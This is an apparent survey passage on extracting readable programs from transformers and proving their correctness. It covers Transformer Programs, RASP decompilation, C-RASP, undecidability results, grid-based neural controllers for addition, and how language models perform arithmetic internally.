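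*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts what a transformer can learn so that the trained network can be converted into a program. The components of an ordinary transformer all add their outputs to the same vector, where the outputs can overlap, but each component of a Transformer Program writes a named variable to its own part of the vector.

An attention head learns which variable to match from, which to match against and which to copy. It also learns a rule that pairs each value of the first variable with a value of the second, such as "from position 5, look at position 4". It copies from the nearest match, or from the start symbol if there is none. A second type of head adds up numbers over all the matching positions, so it can count directly. Each MLP is a lookup table that takes a few variables, usually two, and returns a new one. Finally, a linear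 classifier adds up a score for each possible answer.

Gradient descent cannot choose between variables directly, because there is nothing halfway between reading one and reading another. During training, the network therefore reads a mixture. Option $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(\phi_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\phi_j+g_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\phi_i$ is a learned score, $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during training. Suppose there are two options whose scores, noise included, differ by 0.5. At a temperature of 3 they get weights of 54% and 46%, and at 0.01 the better one gets practically everything. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring option for each choice and convert the result to Python.

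Their simplest example is a network with two heads. Given a sequence such as a1b2b2a, it has to output the number that followed the final letter when that letter appeared earlier, in this case 1. The first head copies the previous token to each position, and the second finds a number whose previous token was that letter. The program made no errors on the test set.

They also trained programs for the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues used to illustrate RASP, with sequences of at most 8 or 16 tokens. Five programs got more than 99% accuracy, and the worst, which ranked tokens by frequency, got 75.69%. Some of the programs were not what a person would write. One head in a sorting program of about 300 lines makes a reasonable guess for a short list instead of following a sorting algorithm. It looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, then raises that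 number's score in those positions.

As inputs grew longer and vocabularies larger, the accuracy of Transformer Programs fell much faster than that of ordinary transformers. In the hardest setting, the gap was more than 50 percentage points. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mostly to training, because they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many of these tasks.

### Right tokens and right answers

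Accuracy in that work means the share of output tokens that are correct. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, also measured sequence accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every scored token in it is right. They trained 2,160 Transformer Programs, 240 for each of nine tasks, and selected the best one for each task. They then tried to improve the results, mainly by changing the training data.

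| Task | Tokens right at first | Answers right at first | Answers right after changes | Wrong answer found after changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | Yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | Yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | Yes |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% | No |
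| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | Yes |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | Yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | Yes |

The double histogram labels each token with the number of distinct values that appear as often as it does. The hints in the last task are letters that mark the position of each digit.

For addition, only a quarter of the tokens were wrong at first, but almost every answer contained at least one, even though the numbers had only one or two digits. Training on a better balance of lengths, with more examples and more heads, raised sequence accuracy to 76.30%, but the final program still gave 31 for 19+22, apparently missing the carry. The readable networks were much worse at addition than Quirke and colleagues' ordinary two-layer transformers, which added numbers of up to 15 digits with at most 199 errors per million. The comparison is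 somewhat unfair, since Lee and colleagues' numbers varied in length and the digits to be added were not at fixed positions.

The improvement in frequency ranking is hard to interpret because the later program was larger, had more training data, and was tested on data with more ties. The 57.60% was also measured before the network's choices became discrete.

### The missing seven

The first histogram program was correct on every input in its test set. Lee and colleagues then used an SMT solver to search for errors, accepting a counterexample only if the extracted Python also gave the wrong output. They found that when the input is seven copies of the symbol 4, the program outputs six at every position instead of seven.

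The code shows why. The program counts seven 4s correctly, but the classifier can choose only among the labels one to six, because those labels came from training data in which no example had the answer seven. Only one in 46,656 random sequences of seven values, drawn from six symbols, repeats a single value throughout, so a test set drawn the same way would probably lack such examples too.

To measure how common such failures were, Lee and colleagues ran a separate model with the same design on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values. It failed on 42 of them: all six sequences in which a value appeared seven times, and 36 of the 216 in which a value appeared six times. A test of 2,000 sequences drawn uniformly at random from this set would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. The missing label cannot explain the 36 failures, because the label for six was available. The training data evidently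 contained too few large counts as well.

Lee and colleagues then retrained the design from five random starting points, replacing 45% of the randomly drawn examples with sequences in which one value was very common. All five models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly, which completely verifies their outputs over the declared domain. However, the check was run on the networks after their choices became discrete, not on the Python extracted from them, and Lee and colleagues do not assume that the two always agree.

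The retrained program chooses its output using both a count and a sum of counts. For seven copies of 4, the count alone favours the wrong label, scoring six at 8.8 and seven at −7.0. The program also sums the counts at all the matching positions, which gives 7 × 7 = 49, and this sum raises seven's score enough for it to win by 67.8 to 54.4. Someone who stopped reading after the counting step would predict the right output but misunderstand how the program computes it.

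The same approach failed for sorting. The original design, trained from five starting points, failed on an average of 11 out of 19,530 inputs. Adding lists with many repeated values to the training data fixed the errors on lists of six copies of one number but raised the average to 48 failures. After about 30 retraining runs with various mixtures, Lee and colleagues had one sorting model without errors. Because the check covered every input, picking the best of many models doesn't undermine the result, as it would with a sampled test. But needing so many runs does mean that the training recipe is unreliable.

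The solver was of limited use on larger domains. For the double histogram, it took about 100 minutes to check sequences of six values, of which there are only 46,656. With seven values it did not finish in eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the Python program on all 279,936 sequences and found no errors. They did not check sequences of eight values, which were also in the training data.

### A correct count and a wrong ranking

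Frequency ranking shows that readable code can explain very little. The task is to list each distinct value once, from most to least common, with ties in order of first appearance. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct output is 4, 3, 1. The first program outputs 4, 4, 1, and the one trained on more ties outputs 4, 1, 1.

Both errors are in second place, so we can compare the scores that each program gives there to the right answer and to its own:

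| Program | Part of the score | Right answer (3) | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 (for 4) |
| First | Count of 4s, which is four | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| First | Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |
| Later | Everything else | 17.165 | 11.629 (for 1) |
| Later | Count of 3s, which is two | −8.129 | +2.142 |
| Later | Total | 9.036 | 13.771 |

Each program counts correctly, but in each the count turns a narrow or comfortable lead for 3 into a loss. In the later program, two occurrences of 3 lower the score of 3 and raise the score of 1. The counting code is easy to follow. The error comes from the classifier, which keeps ordinary decimal weights after everything else has become discrete, and reading those weights doesn't show why they have those values.

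Each program has 96 heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines of Python. Later operations also use the count, so the table does not show everything the count does, and removing it from the program could have other effects. Lee and colleagues say they explained particular errors but did not recover the full ranking algorithm. They can run the implementation line by line, but they have no short algorithm to compare it with.

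### What gets lost when choices harden

During training, a network can come to rely on mixtures of variables. Suppose a head reads 60% of one variable and 40% of another, and later components use both. When the temperature falls or the researcher extracts the code, the head reads only the first variable, so later components no longer receive the second from it.

Partway through one of Lee and colleagues' addition runs, the soft network had a sequence accuracy of 90.50%, but the Python program extracted from it got only 14.16% of answers right. The Python test was, if anything, more lenient, because it ignored filler tokens that the other test counted. Letting training finish, so that the network could adapt as its choices hardened, gave 56.12%, still far below the soft network.

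Results on the double histogram task depended heavily on luck. Five networks all scored above 99.89% while soft, but their final scores were 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%.

Lee and colleagues also wrote Transformer Programs by hand for seven of the tasks, which shows that correct programs exist and that training often fails to find them. Some of the handwritten programs are large, however. The one for adding $n$-digit numbers passes carries along one layer at a time and takes $n+2$ layers, so ten-digit numbers would take twelve. Quirke and colleagues' ordinary transformer added ten-digit numbers with two layers. The program for frequency ranking uses a lookup table whose size grows roughly as the sequence length raised to the power of the vocabulary size. With seven values and six symbols, the table has more than 100,000 entries. Lee and colleagues do not claim that either program is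 as small as possible.

### Formulas instead of lookup tables

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer, a related network whose variables are single numbers instead of categories. Each head copies a number from one position, each small MLP combines two numbers, and the output is a weighted sum. Training again starts with mixtures and gradually sharpens them.

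They then work out what each component does from its behaviour. They test whether each head reads from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest of the last few values. For each MLP, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits recorded inputs and outputs. They substitute these descriptions into each other to get a program.

One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With $x$ for the current bit and $p$ for the previous one, the extracted program computes

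$$v = 3.57\,(p-0.41)(x-0.41) - 0.61, \qquad y = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x + 0.17\,p$$

There are only four cases, so we can check them all. For the bits 00, 01, 10 and 11, the formula gives about 0.01, 1.00, 1.00 and −0.01, which round to the right answers. Zhang and colleagues simplify it to $x + p - 2xp$, which is exactly right for every pair of bits. This doesn't show that the network matches the formula on every input. Fitting formulas to recorded values and comparing answers on test data gives only sampled evidence of that.

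On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, 20 of the extracted programs had a test accuracy that rounded to 1.00. The other four ranged from 0.99 for adding binary numbers to 0.02 for simulating a magnetic field. MIPS, a method for recurrent networks that Michaud and colleagues published in 2024, had perfect scores on 21 of the same tasks. The Discrete Transformer could handle five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS cannot. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formulas could not express, so the success rate applies to tasks that suit the method.

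Zhang and colleagues treat heads that fit neither hypothesis as noise because these heads were redundant or had a negligible effect in their experiments. A proof about every input would also need a bound on that effect.

The network learned a different algorithm when the constraints changed. To find the larger of two consecutive numbers, it normally uses an MLP to compute $p + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-p)$, but without MLPs it learned to select the larger number with attention. Training for readability can therefore lead to a convenient algorithm, but we can't infer from it which algorithm an unconstrained transformer would learn.

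### Recovering programs from ordinary transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the standard way. They first translated each entire network into a variant of RASP. This translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation.

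The exact program is usually far too long to read. It starts with two variables, the token and its position. In the first layer, each head needs four select lines, one for every way of pairing the two variables, and two aggregate lines. Each result is a new variable that the next layer can combine with all the others. With four heads per layer, a one-layer network gives a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network gives one of 16,201,616 lines.

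Huang and colleagues therefore use a form of ablation to remove every line that has little effect on the output. They then replace the remaining matrices, where they can, with simple operations such as "these tokens are equal". For the task of finding the most common character in a string, both networks' programs shrank to the same three lines, which average the tokens to get each character's share of the string, use the shares as scores and pick the highest.

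The transformers were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of 51 to 150. For eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, some transformers could handle the longer inputs, and programs could be extracted from them. For the other three tasks, no transformer handled the longer inputs and no program could be extracted. Of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, 14 had a transformer that could handle the longer inputs, and extraction succeeded for nine of those. In total, extraction succeeded for 17 of the 28 tasks.

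The test for success is fairly weak. A program passes if it gives the same prediction as the network at every scored position on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. Huang and colleagues also select the shortest program that passes, which favours programs near the threshold. The readable program matches the network only approximately and on a sample, although the full translation, which nobody can read, can match it exactly.

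This matters less for the algorithm claim. One extracted program recognises correctly nested brackets up to four deep. It allows an opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are. Anyone can verify that these rules are correct. The evidence that the network follows them is weaker, because it comes from checking agreement on sampled inputs.

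Huang and colleagues argue that a failed extraction can be informative, since networks that cannot handle longer inputs probably don't contain a short program. The bracket tasks are a reason for some caution, because extraction worked for maximum depths of two, four and twelve but failed for three, where the researchers could not make layer normalisation linear. The task is almost the same at each depth, so the network for depth three may well use similar rules that the method could not extract.

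## Can correctness be proved for inputs of every length?

The bracket rules that Huang and colleagues recovered by decompiling are correct for strings of any length, but the evidence that the network follows them covers only strings of up to 150 tokens. Checking every input up to some length would not prove that the network is correct on longer ones. As a counterexample, Papazov and colleagues built a small machine for adding binary numbers that takes every step correctly for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It has 14 internal states, while the correct machine has 11.

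### What changes with length

A transformer's weights stay the same when the input gets longer, but several other things change.

Distances between tokens can change with input length. In Quirke and colleagues' work, the two digits of a pair are six positions apart in five-digit questions and eleven apart in ten-digit questions, so a head that has learned to look six places back would read the wrong digit in the longer questions. Copying has the same problem. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), one can construct a transformer that copies strings of any fixed length, but a trained one is unlikely to keep copying correctly as the strings get longer. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to copy strings with repeated symbols. It correctly copied 100% of test strings of up to 50 symbols,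 32.6% of those with 51 to 100, and none of those with 101 to 150.

Attention also spreads over more tokens as the input gets longer. Suppose the token a head should attend to has a score 5 points above all the others. Softmax gives it $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of any other token. Against 10 other tokens it gets 94% of the attention, against 100 it gets 60%, and against 1,000 only 13%.

Limited precision can make a network fail abruptly as inputs get longer. Suppose a network computes the leading digit of a sum by multiplying each digit by its place value, adding the results and comparing the total with $10^n$. This method is correct at every length in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point it is correct for every pair of seven-digit numbers, but with eight digits a total of 99,999,999 rounds to 100,000,000, so the network outputs an incorrect carry.

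The network's depth is also fixed. Lee and colleagues' handwritten program passes a carry along one digit per layer. A two-layer network cannot do this, so it has to resolve the whole cascade of carries at once, by a method that keeps working as cascades get longer.

### An induction on the carry

For column addition, a proof for every length is short. Let $a_{\le k}$ and $b_{\le k}$ be the numbers formed by the lowest $k+1$ digits of each input, $s_{\le k}$ the answer digits written so far, and $c_k$ the carry out of pair $k$. The claim to maintain, called the invariant, is

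$$a_{\le k} + b_{\le k} = 10^{k+1}c_k + s_{\le k}$$

Before the first step everything is zero, so the invariant holds. At each step the algorithm takes the digits $D_k$ and $D'_k$ and the incoming carry, and produces an answer digit and a new carry with

$$D_k + D'_k + c_{k-1} = 10\,c_k + A_k$$

Multiplying this by $10^k$ and adding the previous invariant gives the next one, because the $c_{k-1}$ terms cancel. Only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of digits and carry need to be checked, and they cover numbers of every length.

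To use this argument on a neural network, we need one that repeats a step, such as a recurrent network that reads one digit pair at a time. We would look for two regions of its internal state space, one meaning "no carry" and one meaning "carry", and show that the network starts in the first. Then, for each of the 200 combinations of region and digit pair, we would show that every state in the region leads to the right answer digit and into the right next region. That is a finite list of claims, although each covers a continuous set of states.

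The same two layers process inputs of every length, with no step repeated for each digit, and an extra digit can change what every head attends to. The proof therefore needs statements with the length $n$ in them, such as "for every $n$, this head puts more than half its attention on the nearest lower pair that does not sum to 9". If the right token's score leads each of the others by a fixed 5 points, that statement becomes false once there are about 150 competing tokens. One remedy, which ordinary transformers usually don't use, is to multiply the scores by $\log n$. A lead of 2 then gives the right token $n^2 times the weight of each of the others, which is enough at any length.

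### What an algorithm can decide

Could a program prove correctness for any given transformer? *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies a basic version of this problem, which is to decide whether a transformer that accepts or rejects its input accepts at least one input. Many verification questions reduce to this one. For example, checking that a network never accepts a badly formed message means checking whether any message is both badly formed and accepted.

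The answer depends on the kind of transformer. Sälzer and colleagues consider encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole input. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) considers transformers whose heads each read only the position with the highest score. These transformers get information about position only from masking, which restricts a head to earlier or to later tokens.

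| Attention | Position information | Arithmetic or length | Deciding whether any input is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax (shared equally among the top scores) | Each position's number, and the sum of all numbers up to it | Exact | Undecidable |
| Hardmax | Same | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Any of these | Any computable code | Inputs of at most $n$ tokens | Decidable, but NP-complete or harder |
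| Softmax or hardmax | A code that repeats | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| One position per head | Masking only | Exact fractions or a fixed number of bits | EXPSPACE-complete |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every transformer in the class. Sälzer and colleagues prove undecidability using a tiling problem, in which tiles may sit next to each other only if their edges match. No algorithm can always tell whether a given set of tiles has a valid arrangement that starts and ends with particular tiles. Sälzer and colleagues build a transformer that reads a list of tiles, works out each tile's row and column from its position, and accepts only if all the neighbours match. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a transformer accepts at least one input would solve the tiling problem, so no such algorithm exists.

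The other labels describe how fast the difficulty grows in the worst case. For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed solution is fast, but no known method always finds a solution quickly. For a problem in NEXPTIME, checking can take exponentially longer. EXPSPACE-complete problems can require memory exponential in the size of the network.

For a transformer that computes with a fixed number of bits and uses a repeating position code, a finite check settles every length. Sälzer and colleagues show that if such a network accepts any input, it accepts one that is at most $2^{p}$ tokens long, where $p$ is a polynomial in the network's size. Any longer input contains a stretch that can be cut out without changing the network's answer. But even if $p$ were only 100, an input of $2^{p}$ tokens would be too long to write down.

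Masking makes verification harder because it lets a network check the order of its input step by step. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe a transformer that accepts only strings of the form 0000a#0001b#0010a#, continuing up to 1111. At each # sign, a head reads the previous # sign and checks that the binary number has gone up by one. A transformer of moderate size can enforce a count up to $2^{2^n}$ by requiring a stack of such rows and comparing each entry with the one in the same column of the row before. For $n=10$, the shortest string it accepts has at least $2^{1024}$ symbols, a number with 309 digits, so every test anyone could run would suggest that the network rejects all inputs.

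Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same strings is also EXPSPACE-complete. The same problem takes polynomial time for deterministic finite automata, which are machines that read one symbol at a time and are always in one of finitely many states. One can convert a masked transformer of this type into an automaton and check the automaton instead, but it may be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

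These results describe the worst case over whole classes of networks, so they don't settle whether one particular small network can be verified. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every network, but not a proof about a given set of weights. Quirke and colleagues' ten-digit adder accepts only finitely many questions, so its correctness is decidable in principle. The hardness proofs also depend on networks built to contain enormous counters, and there is no obvious reason why training on addition would produce them. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such counters. If every head looks only at earlier tokens and settles ties in favour of the leftmost, the problem's complexity is already known to drop to NEXPTIME.

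It is less clear how far the results carry over to softmax attention. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their undecidability and hardness results hold for it. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that a 2026 paper proved undecidability for softmax transformers without position codes, if the number of bits is finite but has no upper limit. The EXPSPACE result of Bergsträßer and colleagues is for heads that read a single position, and networks with such heads can express more than softmax networks with a fixed number of bits.

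### C-RASP, a language of counting

Since transformers in general are so hard to verify, it would help to know which tasks they tend to solve correctly at every length. Researchers use C-RASP, a relative of RASP, to predict this. At each position of a string, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, add and compare counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". The program accepts the string if its last rule is true at the final position.

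To recognise balanced brackets, for instance, it counts opening and closing brackets and marks a violation wherever the closing ones are ahead. The string is balanced if there are no violations and the two counts are equal. For the string [ ] ] [ the program computes:

| | [ | ] | ] | [ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
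| Violation here? | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced so far? | no | yes | no | no |

The counts are equal at the end, but the program rejects the string because of the violation at the third bracket.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a link between C-RASP programs and training. They let programs use repeating position patterns, such as odd and even positions, and fixed short distances, such as "the previous token". They then consider a series of ever larger transformers, where the one with room for $n$ tokens has to match the task on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens while keeping a measure of its complexity close to the minimum. If the task has such a C-RASP program, then from some point in the series onwards, every transformer is also right on inputs of up to $n$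 tokens.

The theorem guarantees only that, from some point in the series onward, each transformer is correct up to its own maximum length, and it doesn't identify that point. It also assumes a perfect fit to all the shorter inputs and doesn't show how gradient descent would find one. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) therefore describes such guarantees as holding under an idealised learning model.

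Whether a task has a C-RASP program predicts well whether trained transformers can handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They considered 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The transformers handled the longer strings for the 13 and failed on the other four. Huang and colleagues chose their training settings using results on lengths of up to 100, so the networks had some help in reaching beyond 50.

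A simplified version of Liu and colleagues' task of remembering a bit is a language with no program, which is consistent with the attention glitches they observed. Parity, deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's, also has no program.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no single network with these kinds of position information can add numbers of every length. If we cut an input of $2N$ tokens in half, the network can use at most $C\log N$ bits from the first half when processing the second, where $C$ depends on the network. Copying needs far more, since every symbol matters, and addition includes copying because adding zero repeats the first number. Even with $C = 100$, the limit for a thousand digits is about 1,000 bits, while the digits contain over 3,300. To handle ever longer numbers, the networks in the series would therefore have to keep growing in depth, number of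 heads, precision or some other measure. Papazov and colleagues report that other position codes and input formats have let transformers add numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, though accuracy falls quickly as the numbers grow.

A task can have a program and still be hard for transformers to learn. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss parity restricted to strings with at most $k$ a's. A C-RASP program exists for every $k$, yet in experiments transformers fail to generalise even at $k = 50$. They attribute this to the program's size, which grows with $k$, because the number of training examples needed may be exponential in that size. Checking only whether a string has more than $k$ a's takes a much shorter program, whose size grows with the number of digits in $k$, and transformers learn that task better.

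Their analysis is also useful for verification. If any two programs of a given size that are not equivalent must disagree on some string below a known length, checking every string up to that length settles whether two such programs are equivalent. No algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP as a whole, but it is computable for two restricted versions, one of which matches what transformers with a fixed number of bits can express. The length is exponential in the size of the programs, but Zetzsche and colleagues prove that if two programs disagree, they disagree on some string with a short description, such as "a repeated a million times, then b".

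### Checking a program at every length

Jiang and colleagues wrote the first automatic verifier for C-RASP programs. It translates them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values. A count becomes "the previous value, plus one if the condition holds now". The program then has a repeated step, so its properties can be proved by induction. Kind2, a model checker that relies on SMT solvers, tries to prove that a property holds after every step, such as that two programs always give the same verdict. If the property fails, Kind2 returns a counterexample string. Because the general problem is undecidable, Kind2 cannot succeed on every program.

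They combined the verifier with a search that makes small random changes to a program and tends to keep those that reduce its errors on a list of examples. In one application, the search looks for a smaller program equivalent to a given one. Each time Kind2 finds a string on which the two programs differ, that string is added to the list and the search resumes. This worked within five minutes for 15 of 18 languages, and checking took between 10 and 91 seconds for each. In the other application, the program must fit labelled examples and reject every string that a looser reference program rejects. This worked for 11 of the 18. None of the tasks is arithmetic; the languages include balanced brackets, strings such as aaabbbccc with equal runs of three letters, and strings in which one letter is in the majority.

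The proof covers strings of every length, but it only shows equivalence to the reference program. Two of the printed reference programs don't match their descriptions. The one described as testing for at least as many a's as b's tests for at least as many b's as a's, and the one described as testing for an a tests for a b. These may be misprints, but proving equivalence to either program as printed would prove something about the wrong language.

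Nothing yet connects these programs to a trained network. The search finds them from examples, without using a transformer, and Jiang and colleagues know of no method for extracting a C-RASP program from an ordinary trained one. A program's existence is also poor evidence about any given network. A two-line program can recognise strings made of an even number of a's, but the transformer Jiang and colleagues trained on this language was right on only 69.4% of test strings at its training lengths and 53.2% at lengths 101 to 150. Huang and colleagues report success on the same language, so the outcome evidently depends on the training. Decompiling does derive a program from a network, but Huang and colleagues checked the match only on samples. A proof about the program would carry over to the network only with a proof that the two agree at every length.

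### Controllers on a grid

Outside transformers, Papazov and colleagues have come closer to such a proof. Their networks are small controllers that work on an unlimited grid of cells, much as a person does sums on squared paper. At each step the controller reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to another cell or stops. The grid holds the digits, so the controller has to remember only a little, such as the current stage of the procedure and the carry. In the simplest version, reading a symbol $x$ multiplies the controller's internal vector by a matrix that belongs to that symbol:

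$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$$

Two more sets of matrices turn the vector into scores for what to write and where to move. The step is the same for numbers of any length.

The controllers also train on more detailed data than an addition transformer does. Each training trace records every symbol that a correct procedure reads and writes and every move it makes, but not its internal states. After training on 25 traces for binary addition or 250 for decimal, all on numbers of at most three digits, some controllers could add 5,000-digit numbers. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps, and successful controllers performed every step correctly.

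Even so, Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take two machines of this kind and compute an input length up to which testing is enough to show that they always agree. They therefore extract a discrete machine from each controller and reason about the extracted machine. One method runs the controller on random inputs, groups internal vectors that lie close together and treats each group as a state. The other applies to controllers whose matrices contain the probabilities of moving between states. Further training pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the researchers then keep only the most likely transition.

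They give eight proofs that an extracted machine follows the intended procedure on inputs of every length. The proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and a machine that can run any program for a simple idealised computer. Each proof matches the extracted states to stages of the intended procedure and shows that every permitted step preserves the match, as in the induction on the carry. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the proofs. The researchers checked the arguments themselves, including the induction that extends the finite lists of transitions to every length. Separate programs check only the lists. The undecidability result doesn't rule out these proofs, because each concerns one particular machine.

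Applying the proofs to the neural controllers requires a further assumption. For machines extracted by grouping vectors, the assumption is that every untested run would fit the same state diagram. In one example the diagram stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

For the controllers with probabilities, the assumption is more specific. The internal vector must always stay within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the vector that stands for the correct state, however long the run. If $\mu$ is the smallest lead that the correct action ever has in that state, and rounding changes each score by at most $\rho$, the controller always acts correctly when

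$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho$$

It is hard to show that $\varepsilon$ stays small. During training, the probabilities of the second most likely transitions fell to about $10^{-7}$. If each step moved that much probability out of the correct state and none returned, less than 1% would be left after 50 million steps. Some probably returns, because different states can lead to the same next state. Longer training reduced the amount lost per step to the smallest positive number the format can represent, which makes a failure very unlikely in any run a computer could finish. But that amount is still not zero, and the researchers support the bound for runs of every length by experiment, without proving it.

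## How far does verification reach into language models?

Papazov and colleagues trained their controllers on a record of every step of one procedure. A language model instead learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and it uses the same weights for many other tasks. Addition is still a good place to start, because few other tasks people give these models have an exact specification.

### Errors at the edge of a carry

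*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 10,000 random sums, a hundred for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most of the models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Two kinds of error account for 87.9% of the mistakes made by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may score better.

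The first kind is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted a few places. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three.

In the second kind of error, the model carries a 1 from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from one that totals 10. About 19% of the columns in a random sum have one of these totals. Bie and colleagues found that the errors look largely independent, so if the model makes an error on each such column with probability $p$, it gets a sum with $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. A 100-digit sum has about 19 such columns, so with $p$ at only 1%, carry errors alone would make about one 100-digit sum in six wrong.

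Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a mechanism that would produce this second kind of error. They studied Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, as it added three ten-digit numbers. The carry into any column is the whole-number part of

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. For the hundreds column of 123+392+136, this gives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. Their hypothesis is that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some random error and then rounds down. Mistakes should therefore cluster where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. A neighbouring column that totals 9 puts $\Phi$ between 0.9 and 1, and one that totals 10 puts it between 1 and 1.1, which is where Bie and colleagues found the errors in other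 models.

If the hypothesis is right, long carry cascades are the worst case. For the carry into the ten-thousands column, $\Phi$ is 0.9999 for 55555+44444 and exactly 1 for 55555+44445. Unless the noise is far smaller than this 0.0001 gap, the model can do little better than chance. However, the evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from reading values out of the model's final layer. This shows that the information is present, but not whether the model computes its carries this way.

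### Several accounts of two-digit addition

Most researchers who study arithmetic inside language models use smaller numbers, so that each operand and the answer take up a single token. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), describes the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later MLP layers perform most of the computation. Many respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron, for instance, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226−68. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effect usually gives the correct answer the highest score.

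Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they could describe the internal vector for a number $a$ fairly well with nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

Each value of $T$ places the number on a circle, and the circles and the straight line for $a$ together form a kind of helix. On the circle with $T=10$, 36 sits at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Adding the angles gives one and a half turns, which is the position for 5, the last digit of 95. The other circles and the line provide the remaining information about the sum. This is the clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition, applied at several periods at once. In GPT-J, attention heads bring both numbers to the last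 position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. For 36+59, one path estimates the sum while another works out that it ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if the last digit is correct and the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the number ending in 5 nearest the estimate is the exact answer. Verifying this method over a domain would require proving that the estimate's error stays below 5 for every input in that domain.

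The most detailed follow-up is *Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026). To find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B first computes 6+8=14 and then converts 14 to February. In the MLP at layer 18, 28 neurons do much of the addition, both for plain sums and for months, weekdays and hours. They form clusters with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each cluster outputs the sum as a position on a circle with that period. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping them and zeroing the rest of that MLP left it at 86%.

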